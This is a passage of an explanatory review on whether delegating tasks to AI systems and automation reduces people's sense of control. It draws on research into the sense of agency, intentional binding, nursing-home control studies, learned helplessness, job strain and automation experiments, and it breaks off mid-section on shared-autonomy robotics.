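# Psychological harm from losing control when tasks are delegated to AI

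## What does it mean to feel in control, and how is it measured?

Delegating to AI means handing a task or decision to an AI system. People choose to delegate when they ask a chatbot to draft a letter. Employers, banks and hospitals also delegate decisions about other people, for example when they use software to rank job applicants or set shifts. Psychologists have long linked the belief that one controls one's own life to better health and mood, which raises the worry that delegation could harm people even when the AI does the job well. Testing this requires measuring the feeling of control separately from the control people actually have.

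Suppose a woman asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf) to book her a hotel on a quiet street in Lisbon, within a set budget. The agent compares several hundred hotels, shows her three and books the one she picks. She may well feel that she chose the hotel, but the agent discarded nearly all the options before she saw any, and if the three hotels are similar, her pick changed little. If the agent instead books a room without showing her any options, she may feel that she had no part in the choice, even though the agent picked a quiet street because she asked for one.

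Felt control is a person's belief or feeling that what happens depends on them. Real influence is how much the outcome would change if their input changed. Felt control probably exceeds real influence when someone picks from three similar hotels, and probably falls below it when an AI agent books a hotel without asking them.

### Real influence as a difference in probability

Real influence can be written as a simple subtraction:

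real influence = P(outcome | input A) − P(outcome | input B)

Here P(outcome | input A) is the probability of the outcome when the person gives input A. Suppose the agent books a quiet hotel 90% of the time when the woman asks for one and 30% of the time when she does not mention noise. Her request has an influence of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the agent books one 30% of the time either way, her influence is zero. A negative number would mean asking for quiet makes a quiet hotel less likely.

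The two probabilities have to come from the same situation with only the input changed. If travelers who ask for quiet also tend to travel in winter, when quiet rooms are easier to find, comparing them with travelers who don't ask would overstate the effect of asking. The result also applies to only one outcome and one pair of inputs. The woman may have a lot of influence over which street she stays on but none over which of her personal details the agent passes to the hotel.

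Influence in this sense is not the same as responsibility. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, an article on intentional action, describes Peter, a member of a firing squad. Peter knows whether he pulled the trigger, and if he did, he has a sense of having fired. He does not know whether his bullet hit the prisoner or whether his rifle held the customary blank. If enough other bullets hit, the prisoner dies whether or not Peter fires, so his influence over the death is zero under the formula, but few people would conclude that he bears no responsibility.

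### Four combinations

Felt control and real influence can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. Both are high for a translator who rewrites an AI system's draft sentence by sentence, and both are low for a loan applicant who is rejected by a bank's software and has nobody to appeal to. An office worker who turns a thermostat that is not connected to the heating may feel in control without having real influence. The thermostat is a placebo control, meaning a button, slider or choice that appears to work but does not have its stated effect. A viewer can also have real influence without feeling in control, as on a video platform whose software learns from every clip the viewer skips. Each skip changes what comes next, and the viewer may never notice.

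There is evidence that people's sense of control can change while their actual control stays the same. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, review findings that people's sense of agency tends to fall when they see an AI system as more of an agent, even when their objective level of control doesn't change. Dewey and Knoblich (2014) report a simpler case in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*. In two tasks, 78 people pressed a key that always produced a tone, then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they felt that their key presses had produced it. The average rating was 6.99 in the task where the tone always came 50 milliseconds after the press, and 5.90 in the task where the delay varied between 200 and 1,200 milliseconds. The tasks differed in other ways too (people judged loudness in one and duration in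 the other), but Dewey and Knoblich attribute the drop to the delay, in line with earlier work.

People can also keep feeling in control while their real influence shrinks. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people used a keyboard to steer a dot to a target while the computer ignored some of their commands, which sometimes improved their success rate. When the dot responded with a long delay, people reported more agency if they reached the target, despite the ignored commands. If this carries over to AI, people using a competent assistant could feel in control of a result they did little to produce.

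### Neighboring terms

Felt control is an umbrella term, and researchers in different fields study different things under it.

The sense of agency is the moment-to-moment experience of causing an action and its effects. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, follow other psychologists in dividing it into a feeling of agency, which is low-level and comes before any reflection, and a judgement of agency, which is the explicit conclusion "I did that." The most common explanation is the comparator model. When a person moves, the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict how the movement will look and feel, then compares that prediction with sensory feedback. The sense of agency arises when the two match and weakens when they don't. Charalampaki and colleagues point out that the model started as an account of bodily movement, and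 that researchers dispute whether it extends to effects outside the body. Booking a hotel through an AI agent involves almost no movement, so the user's sense of agency would have to rest mostly on other cues, such as beliefs about who did what.

Limerick and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over detailed movements made no difference to people's sense of agency once they had control over the goal. This suggests that delegation need not reduce the sense of agency much, but these were laboratory tasks, very different from setting a goal for an AI agent and leaving it to work for an afternoon.

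Perceived control is a broader belief that one can affect what happens. It can concern the future, and people can hold it while doing nothing. Psychologists also measure locus of control, a person's general tendency to think that life depends on themselves or on outside forces. Locus of control seems to differ from the sense of agency. In Dewey and Knoblich's experiment, locus-of-control scores did not correlate with people's ratings of whether they had caused the tones.

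Job control is how much say a worker has in what they do and how, when and how fast they do it. Unlike the other terms, it describes the job rather than the person, although researchers usually measure it by asking the worker. In self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation, autonomy is the need to act in ways one endorses. Someone who gladly hands over a chore therefore keeps their autonomy, though they might have very little if they had to do every step by hand under orders they resented.

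Self-efficacy is confidence that one can do a task oneself. A translator can remain confident in their ability after an employer gives all the translating to software, and can also lose that confidence while keeping the same say over how the software works. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it. A person might direct every revision of an AI-written speech and feel in control, yet still not feel that the speech is theirs.

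### Who delegates, and how much

It also matters who decided to delegate. The woman with the hotel booking chose to delegate and can take the task back. When an insurance company installs an AI system to draft decisions on claims, the claims handler works with it because a manager requires it, and can stop only by persuading the manager or leaving the job. A policyholder whose claim the system rejects did not choose the system, does not work with it, and may not know it exists. All three people might report the same low level of felt control, but it may not mean the same thing to each of them. Volunteers in laboratory experiments are closest to the claims handler, since they use the computer as the experimenter tells them to, but their sessions end after an hour.

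The level of automation is how much of choosing, preparing and carrying out an action the machine does. Researchers use scales of various lengths. Four steps are enough to show the idea:

| Level | The machine | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No automation | Does nothing | Finds a hotel, fills in the form and books |
| 2. Advice | Proposes hotels | Picks one and books it |
| 3. Action on approval | Picks a hotel, fills in the form and books if the person agrees | Approves or rejects |
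| 4. Full automation | Picks a hotel and books it | Hears about it afterwards, if at all |

A higher level gives the person fewer chances to act, but it does not determine how much influence they have. At level 3, a person may change the outcome a great deal by reading each proposal and rejecting the bad ones, but someone who approves everything does not change it at all. At level 4, the instructions a person gives in advance may determine nearly all of the outcome.

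### Ratings and intentional binding

The obvious way to measure how much control people feel is to ask them. Dewey and Knoblich asked, "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?", with answers running from "not at all" to "very much." Questions like this are easy to ask and suit tasks of any length, but people may not have a clear experience to report. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, notes that people are usually only minimally aware of their agency while they act, unlike their awareness of what they see, for example. According to *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* (2026), answers can also shift with how alert a person is or how demanding the task is.

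For these reasons many researchers use an indirect measure, intentional binding, which is the tendency to underestimate the time between one's own voluntary action and its effect. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, had nine people watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks people pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been when they pressed. In others they heard a tone and reported where the hand had been when they heard it. In the most important blocks, the key press caused the tone 250 milliseconds later, and people reported the time of either the press or the tone.

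When the key press and the tone occurred separately, people judged that the press happened 6 milliseconds later than it did and the tone 15 milliseconds later. With those errors, a real gap of 250 milliseconds would seem to last 259. When the press caused the tone 250 milliseconds later, people judged the press to be 21 milliseconds later than it was and the tone 31 milliseconds earlier, so the gap seemed to last 198 milliseconds. The binding effect is the difference between the two perceived gaps, 61 milliseconds.

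Haggard and colleagues then repeated the procedure with involuntary movements. A magnetic pulse to the brain's motor area made the person's hand twitch, and the tone followed after the same 250 milliseconds. The perceived gap grew by 58 milliseconds, but it hardly changed when the pulse made a click without causing a movement. The results seemed to show that binding depends on intention, and binding became a popular stand-in for the sense of agency. Researchers have since used it well beyond key presses, including in an aircraft experiment on whether automation weakens operators' sense of agency.

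### Does binding track agency or causation?

A voluntary key press differs from an involuntary twitch in more than intention. People can predict when they will press a key, but not when a magnetic pulse will make them twitch. They may also think that the key press caused the tone, but that the twitch only happened to come before it. Critics therefore argue that binding shows only that a person has connected two events, as cause and effect or as parts of one episode.

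Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to test whether binding requires an intentional action. Participants either pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand replay a press, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was as strong for the replayed press as for the real one, although participants reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and an external signal, all made similarly predictable. People judged the interval no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but they judged it shorter after either kind of movement than after the external signal.

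Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, kept the voluntary action and changed only what participants believed about it. In one condition, a symbol on the screen changed color after the participant pressed a key. In the other, the symbol had already been changing color at random, so the change after the key press seemed like it would have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible for the color change only in the first condition, but intentional binding did not differ between the two.

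Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to reproduce the virtual-reality result in three experiments with 26 people each, and could not. In all three, participants judged the interval to be shorter after their own press than after a replayed one: 271 against 335 milliseconds on average in the first, 315 against 351 in the second, and 378 against 410 in the third, which followed the original procedure closely. They conclude that intention does drive binding. They could not establish why their results differ from the original ones, though they suspect the older hand-tracking equipment. However, participants moved their hand when they pressed the button but not when they watched a replay, so the extra binding could come from the movement. Kong and colleagues used passive movements to address this problem, and the advantage of voluntary action disappeared.

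On balance, the critics have the stronger case, at least about measurement. Even if intention contributes something, binding can stay the same while people's sense of having caused an outcome changes, so it is a poor measure of that sense. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, add that researchers often calculate it badly. Binding is a difference between a voluntary condition and a baseline, so showing that something changes binding requires comparing two such differences. Kong and colleagues revisited a study that had reported stronger binding for nearby events than for distant ones, and found that the difference was about 11 milliseconds on a computer screen and 1 millisecond on a real table.

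People with stronger binding also don't reliably give higher ratings, as they should if both measured the same feeling. Among Dewey and Knoblich's 78 participants, the correlations between binding and ratings from the same task ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, and none were statistically significant. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.3, so a weaker link remains possible. It was also fairly clear in that experiment who had caused the tones, which may have made the ratings less informative.

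Other studies also find that indirect measures of the feeling of control do not consistently match self-reports. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) reports no association between binding and questionnaire scores in patients or healthy volunteers. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), the two measures correlated when the effect came 200 milliseconds after the action, but not at 400 or 600. *Human bodies in virtual worlds* (Girondini, Mariano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 virtual-reality papers and found limited agreement between indirect measures and self-reports when experimenters interfered with people's control over a virtual body.

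A more basic difficulty in studying delegation to AI is that binding experiments usually involve intervals of a fraction of a second, while an AI agent may work for minutes or hours before it produces anything. Limerick and colleagues warn that the method may not suit interactions that last much longer than those intervals. Studies of such tasks therefore have to rely mainly on what people report, which is evidence only of felt control. To measure real influence, a researcher has to change the person's input and see whether the outcome changes.

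## Why might losing control harm a person, and when is giving it up a relief?

A person can notice that they have less control without being worse off, but psychologists have proposed several ways the loss could do harm. The simplest is stress, because a threat is harder to bear when a person believes they cannot stop it. Another is helplessness, in which people who have failed enough times may stop trying even where trying would work. According to self-determination theory, feeling controlled by others also frustrates the need for autonomy, which reduces wellbeing. People who stop doing a task may also lose the skill, the confidence that came from doing it well, and some of what made the work worthwhile.

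Which of these matters depends on the task. Someone who lets an AI agent book a holiday faces no serious threat, so there is little reason to expect stress or helplessness. A writer who gladly hands drafting to a chatbot could still lose skill and satisfaction. When there is a threat, not understanding it can add to the distress. Zukier (2017), in *Flipping Patients and Frames*, argues that people especially fear dangers that seem random or could strike at any moment, and that finding meaning in an illness relieves some of that fear. So a patient might suffer less from a decision they had no part in if somebody explains it.

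### Plants and visitors in nursing homes

The best-known experiments on control and wellbeing took place in nursing homes, where staff make many decisions that residents used to make for themselves. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) compared two floors of a home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could make choices about their daily lives, and each had a plant to look after. On the other, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and cared for the plants.

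Residents on the first floor became more alert and active than those on the second, and their general sense of wellbeing improved. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, reports that average happiness on the first floor rose from 6.31 a week before the talk to 6.65 three weeks after it. On the second floor, it fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The 0.49-point difference between the two changes was statistically significant.

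The design makes it hard to say what caused the difference. The researchers picked two floors with similar residents and chose at random which floor got which talk, but each talk went to only one floor. Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that one floor might have had better staff, more sunshine or fitter residents. The floors already differed by 0.32 points in happiness before the experiment, and the happiness figures cover only 45 people, about half of those eligible. Residents on the first floor received a speech, real choices and a living thing to care for, all at once. Any of these could have helped, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feeling in control from that of having real influence. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, a smaller experiment with 14 residents in each group, also combined a message about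 responsibility with real opportunities for control.

Langer and Rodin returned 18 months later and reported that the benefits had lasted. Most strikingly, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30%) (Green, 2014). The original article gave a z-score of 3.14 for this difference, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. A correction published the following year lowered the score to about 1.73. Green notes that this gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

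The data do not establish Hall's conclusion that control had no true effect on mortality. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the same counts, of about 0.85 to 6.7. The data are therefore consistent with a large benefit, no benefit, or a slight harm. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the residents as 91 independent cases when they lived on only two floors.

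In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*, Schulz (1976) used a better design. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups. One group decided how often a student visited and how long each visit lasted. Another knew in advance when the student would come but had no say. The third group had unannounced student visits, and the fourth had no visits.

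The residents who controlled the visits ended up healthier, happier and more active than those with unannounced visits or none. But so did the residents who only knew when the visits would happen, and Schulz found no significant difference between the group with control and the group with only advance notice. With about ten people in each group, he could have missed a modest difference. Still, much of the apparent benefit of control may come from knowing what will happen next, and an AI system could tell people that without giving them any say.

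Schulz and Hanusa (1978), in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, followed up the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment. Those who had benefited from controlling or predicting the visits had declined sharply once it ended, while the others had stayed stable. Losing the students' company can't fully explain the decline, since the residents with unannounced visits lost it too. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that taking control away from people who have grown used to it may be worse than never giving it to them.

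### Learned helplessness, and its reversal

Experiments on dogs in the 1960s seemed to show that a lack of control leads to passivity. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) put dogs in a harness and gave them electric shocks. One group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in a second group received shocks as long as those given to a dog in the first, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks at this stage. By the formula for real influence, the first group had a lot of influence over the shocks and the second had none, although both received the same amount of shock.

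A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. None of the eight dogs that had been able to stop them failed that often, and only one of the eight that had received no earlier shocks did. Seligman and Maier inferred that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and still expected this in the box, where jumping would have worked.

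Almost fifty years later, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* that their original theory was backwards. They argue that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, which activate serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem that suppress attempts to escape. An animal instead learns that it has control. When it does, part of the prefrontal cortex quiets the brainstem cells, and the animal keeps trying to escape.

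The main evidence comes from experiments on rats. When researchers switched off the prefrontal region while rats were receiving shocks they could stop, the rats later behaved as if they had had no control. When researchers activated the region during shocks the rats could not stop, the rats later behaved as if they had had control. These results imply that control protects an animal only if its brain detects it, and that experience of control can protect against later helplessness. Other experiments on rats support the second implication.

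The theory concerns bad events that go on for a long time, so it covers much less of AI delegation than its name might suggest. It could apply when a system keeps rejecting a person's benefit claims no matter what evidence they send, but it gives no reason to think that someone who lets an AI agent sort their email will become helpless.

### Autonomy as a need

Self-determination theory implies that being controlled can hurt a person even when nothing bad happens to them, for example when others pressure them or ignore their views. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence of this in residential care. Residents who experienced more autonomy had higher wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.33 across 18 studies. Those who felt more controlled had lower wellbeing, with a weaker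 correlation of −0.16. Squaring these correlations shows that autonomy could account for about 11% of the differences in wellbeing, and feeling controlled for about 3%.

These correlations do not show which way the effect runs. Depression may make residents feel ignored, and healthy residents may have more autonomy because they need less help. The measures of autonomy were also broad, and some included feeling capable and close to other people, which overlaps with wellbeing. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomized trials. A program designed to support autonomy reduced residents' anxiety in one, and a different program increased their physical activity in the other.

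Much larger studies of general beliefs about control have similar problems. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 22,793 Americans, most of them over 50, for up to 12 years, during which 5,027 died. People in the top quarter for sense of control had a 21% lower risk of death at any given time than those in the bottom quarter, after adjustment for education, smoking, exercise, self-rated health and other factors. People whose sense of control fell during the study had an 81% higher risk than those whose score did not change.

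The data cannot establish that these changes affect mortality, although Li and colleagues call the link causal. Participants reported whether they agreed with statements such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me." Someone with advanced heart disease may agree because it is true, so a falling score could reflect the illness that later kills them. Li and colleagues adjusted for participants' own ratings of their health but not for diagnosed diseases.

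### Job control and heart disease

An advantage of research on work is that workers' control depends partly on what employers allow, not only on what workers believe. Most of this research builds on a model from Karasek's *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979). Karasek argued that heavy demands harm workers mainly when they have little say over how to meet them. He called jobs with high demands and low control "high-strain" jobs. He expected "active" jobs, where both are high, to encourage learning. Skills may waste away in "passive" jobs, where both are low.

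One simple way to write the model is:

strain = a + b × demands − c × control − d × (demands × control)

Here a is a baseline, and b, c and d show how strongly each term affects strain. An extra unit of control reduces strain by c + d × demands. If d is zero, control helps by the same amount however demanding the job is. The buffer hypothesis is that d is positive, so control helps more in demanding jobs. *Ten Years On* (Häusser and colleagues, 2010) reviewed a decade of studies and found good support for separate effects of demands and control on wellbeing, but much weaker support for the buffer hypothesis.

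In this model, the effect of software that takes over a worker's decisions depends on what happens to the workload. The job would become passive if the software also took over much of the work, and high-strain if it raised the pace, which is the usual worry about algorithmic management.

The most influential evidence on heart disease comes from Whitehall II, a study of about 10,000 British civil servants that began in 1985. *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma et al., 1997) compared people who reported low job control in two surveys three years apart with people who reported high control in both. The odds of new heart disease were 1.93 times as high in the low-control group. Low control also predicted heart disease when the researchers used independent assessments of the jobs, so pessimism among respondents is unlikely to explain the whole result. Job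 demands did not predict heart disease, contrary to what Karasek's model would suggest.

However, civil servants with little control also had lower job grades, with less pay and status. Bosma and colleagues adjusted for grade, but grade may not capture childhood poverty, savings or housing, which could affect both a person's job and their risk of heart disease.

*Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (Kivimäki et al., 2012) pooled individual records from 13 European studies with 197,473 participants. People in high-strain jobs had a 23% higher risk of heart disease than other workers. The increase was 43% in studies that had already published on the question and 16% in those that had not, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish striking results. The overall link persisted after adjustment for socioeconomic status and lifestyle. Excluding the first five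 years of follow-up did not weaken it, so undiagnosed heart disease at the start probably does not explain it.

About 15% of workers in these studies had high-strain jobs. If the link is entirely causal, job strain accounts for 0.15 × 0.23 / (1 + 0.15 × 0.23), or a little over 3%, of heart disease cases. That would matter for public health, but it is a small added risk for any one worker. The estimate is for high demands and low control combined, so it does not isolate the effect of low control.

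A later review, *Psychosocial Work Stressors and Risk of All-Cause and Coronary Heart Disease Mortality* (Taouk et al., 2020), found that workers with low job control had a 21% higher risk of death from any cause and a 50% higher risk of death from heart disease. Another, *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Clinical Depression* (Madsen et al., 2017), found that workers with job strain had a 77% higher risk of depression in published studies, but a 27% higher risk of hospital-treated depression in unpublished data. Pooling studies makes the estimates more precise, but if low-control jobs have the same other disadvantages in every study, the confounding remains.

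Experiments that change how much control workers have would be more convincing. *The Psychosocial and Health Effects of Workplace Reorganisation* (Egan et al., 2007) reviewed 18 studies of schemes that gave employees more say. Several found that mental health improved when employees' control increased, though some of the gains may have been short-lived. In two studies where the scheme coincided with job losses, health got worse. Low job control probably does some harm to mental health, while its effect on the heart is less certain and probably modest.

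### When people would rather not be in control

People often hand over control without apparent harm. Airline passengers don't want to fly the plane, and most patients would not want to direct their own surgery. Bandura (2001), in *Social Cognitive Theory*, calls this proxy agency, which means getting what one wants through someone who has more skill, power or time. He argues that people turn to a proxy when they lack the means to act themselves, when they think someone else would do better, or when they don't want the burden of direct control. On this view, a person who delegates to a capable AI agent can increase their influence over outcomes by giving up control over the steps.

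Bandura also warns that people who rely on a proxy depend on its competence and goodwill, and miss the practice that would have built their own skills. A traveler who has always used an AI agent to plan trips may be satisfied with every trip and still be unable to plan one when the agent fails.

*Controllability and Human Stress* (Miller, 1979) explains why control sometimes calms people and sometimes does not. Its minimax hypothesis is that people value control over a threat because it limits how bad things can get. A person who trusts their own response most will want to keep control, but should feel safer giving it up if they think someone else is more reliable. On this hypothesis, the stress of delegating to an AI system depends on what the person believes about it. A passenger who trusts their own driving more than a self-driving car's may find the ride stressful even if the car is the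 better driver.

More control can also make people feel worse. *Negative Reactions to Increases in Perceived Personal Control* (Burger, 1989) identified three situations where this tends to happen. People may worry about how they will look if they choose badly. They may be less likely to get the result they want than if someone else were in charge. Or control may make an unpleasant event more predictable, so that they dwell on it.

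Responsibility for a terrible decision can be especially painful. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents who had faced the withdrawal of life support from their infants, and also ran experiments with hypothetical cases. People felt worse when they made the decision themselves than when doctors made the same one for them.

Control may also become less valuable when there is little left to achieve with it. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* reports that older people who felt more in control were less likely to die over the next 11 years. But *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found no such benefit among very old people, and raises the possibility that accepting limited control helped some of them. This is speculative because the evidence is again observational.

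People do not always hand over control when someone else would do better. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), participants could make simple choices for money or delegate them, paying a fee to delegate in some cases and to keep control in others. They kept control more often than would have earned them the most, even when the researchers accounted for how good participants thought they were at the task, and they seemed to know they were giving up money. People evidently value choosing for its own sake, at least when the stakes are small and the choice is easy.

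### What each account predicts

| Account | Delegation should do harm when | Delegation should be harmless or a relief when |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Something bad could happen and the person trusts themselves more than the AI to prevent it | The person believes the AI is more reliable |
| Helplessness | Bad outcomes continue whatever the person does | The person can see that their actions change the outcome |
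| Need for autonomy | Others impose it or ignore the person's views | The person endorses it |
| Demand-control model | The worker loses say while demands stay high | Demands fall and the worker keeps their say |
| Competence and meaning | The task was a source of skill or pride | The task was a chore |

In some cases, the accounts lead to the same prediction. A person who chooses to give a tedious task to an AI system they trust should feel relieved, while a warehouse worker whose employer brings in unreliable software that sets a faster pace should feel worse.

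The three theories make different predictions about a claims handler whose employer installs an accurate AI system without consulting anyone. If the handler trusts the system, the minimax hypothesis predicts less stress. Self-determination theory predicts that the handler will resent having no say, however accurate the system is. If the workload also falls, the demand-control model predicts a passive job, with little strain but fewer chances to learn. A researcher who measured only stress might conclude that the system had done no harm, even if the handler had become less skilled and less interested in the work.

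## Does automation make operators feel less in control?

Automation tends to make people feel less in control when it takes over whole steps of a task. When it only corrects what they are already doing, they may feel as much in control as before, or slightly more. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory experiments in which volunteers steer a cursor, a simulated aircraft or a robot arm. The automation in these experiments is much simpler than today's AI systems, but researchers can change how much it does while keeping the task the same.

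### How automation could weaken the feeling

According to the comparator model, people feel in control when the effects of a movement match the brain's prediction. Automation could disturb this match. If the machine acts and the person does not move, the brain has no motor command on which to base a prediction. If the machine responds late or does something unexpected, the feedback doesn't match the prediction. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) adds that some of the feeling arises before the action, from how easily a person selects it. Someone who never selects an action lacks this source of the feeling too.

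The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued instead that people infer their agency from what they notice during and after an event. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) lists the three cues in his account: priority (the person thought of the action before it happened), consistency (what happened matches what they planned) and exclusivity (nothing else could have caused it). In one of Wegner's experiments, people stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them made a series of movements with outstretched arms. When people heard each movement announced in advance, they reported some control over the helper's hands.

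When a pilot has to turn away from another aircraft, priority is missing if the autopilot picks a new heading before the pilot has thought of one, and consistency is missing if it picks a heading the pilot would not have chosen. Exclusivity is in doubt whenever the pilot knows that the autopilot could have made the turn, even if the pilot made it.

However, automation can also improve consistency by correcting people's errors, which brings the result closer to what they intended. By Wegner's cues, helpful automation should therefore lower felt control because the machine is a rival cause, but also raise it because the person got what they wanted. The comparator model predicts that felt control will fall if the correction is large enough to notice. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025) challenges that model and argues that a person's goals matter more than their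 predictions, in which case helpful automation might reduce felt control only a little.

### When the machine takes over whole steps

The first well-known experiment on this question is *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012). Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, none of them expert at flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow a route. When another aircraft appeared in its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The computer always detected the conflict, but the researchers varied who did the rest:

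| Setting | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic choice | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic choice and entry | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Fully automated | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Participants completed nine trials in each setting. A green light and a sound confirmed the command, and a message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later to show whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants estimated the delay between the button press and the message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. In the fully automated setting, they estimated the delay from the green light instead. After each set of trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver.

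The ratings fell with each added step of automation. The estimated delays grew longer, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as weaker intentional binding and so a weaker sense of agency. The estimates changed with automation when the real delay was 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, but not when it was 750.

The low ratings under full automation are unsurprising, since participants did nothing. In the two middle settings, though, participants still pressed the button, and no heading took effect until they did. They had a lot of influence over whether the aircraft turned but little over which way. Their lower ratings may have accurately reflected their smaller role in the maneuver.

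Berberian and colleagues also found an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's delay estimates and ratings across the four settings, and took this as evidence that binding measures agency. This evidence is weak because any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four settings, even if they measure different things.

A larger experiment found the same pattern in ratings. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had 43 students inflate virtual balloons for money. Each pump earned a little more, but a student who let the balloon burst earned nothing from it. The computer always did the pumping, and the student could stop it at any time. The settings differed only in how the pumping began:

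- The student chose both the key and the moment to start.
- The student chose the moment, but the computer specified the key.
- The student had to press a specified key within two seconds of a prompt.
- The computer started by itself.

Students' average rating of their control over the inflation fell from 5.12 out of 7 in the first setting to 4.58, 4.10 and 3.77 in the others, even though their earnings depended on when they stopped, which they controlled equally in all four. But they were asked about the inflation, so they may reasonably have counted control over starting it too.

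### When the machine helps with a continuous action

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found a very different pattern. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the center of a moving bar. The computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage, and the researchers did not mention this help. With a as the level of automation, the rule was:

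displayed error = (1 − a) × actual error

If a participant's joystick position would have put the cursor 100 pixels off center under manual control, the cursor appeared 67 pixels off at 33% automation and 10 pixels off at 90%. Under full automation, it was always on center. Participants' actual influence over the cursor therefore fell steadily as automation rose.

On a seven-point scale, participants felt significantly more in control at 33% automation than under manual control. Their ratings did not differ significantly from manual control at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90% automation, and were lower only at 95% and 100%. People could apparently lose 90% of their influence over the cursor without clearly feeling less in control, though with 30 people per experiment, Ueda and colleagues could have missed small differences.

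Participants rated their performance higher under full automation than under manual control, even though they felt less in control of the cursor. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people take credit for good results while they can't easily tell the computer's corrections from their own movements, and stop when the mismatch becomes too large. They caution that the point at which this happens probably depends on the task. A tanker responds slowly to steering, so its operators find it hard to predict what their own actions will do and might keep feeling in control at even higher levels of automation.

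An experiment with the dot-steering task described earlier also supports the idea that good results make people feel in control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students steer a dot that responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each key press. When the computer ignored their wrong presses, the students were faster and rated their control higher at the two longer delays, but not at 100 milliseconds.

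Even luck can affect how much control people feel they have. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants moved a dot to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded only if the target was white when the dot arrived. They reported more control after successes than after failures, although their actions were almost identical.

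This helps reconcile the aircraft and joystick experiments. In the aircraft task, the computer took over separate steps, so participants could easily tell which ones were theirs. In the joystick task, participants kept moving throughout, and the computer's corrections blended into their movements. They could also see the results improve. The balloon experiment fits this explanation too, because having the computer start the pumping gave students no obvious advantage.

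Another difference is that Ueda and colleagues' participants did not know about the help. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment similar to Wen's in which assistance raised felt control even when people knew about it. Participants also answered different questions, in one study about whether they had caused a maneuver and in the other about whether a cursor was under their control.

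Better performance during continuous action is not always enough, however. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can with a joystick. The computer combined the person's command with its own:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

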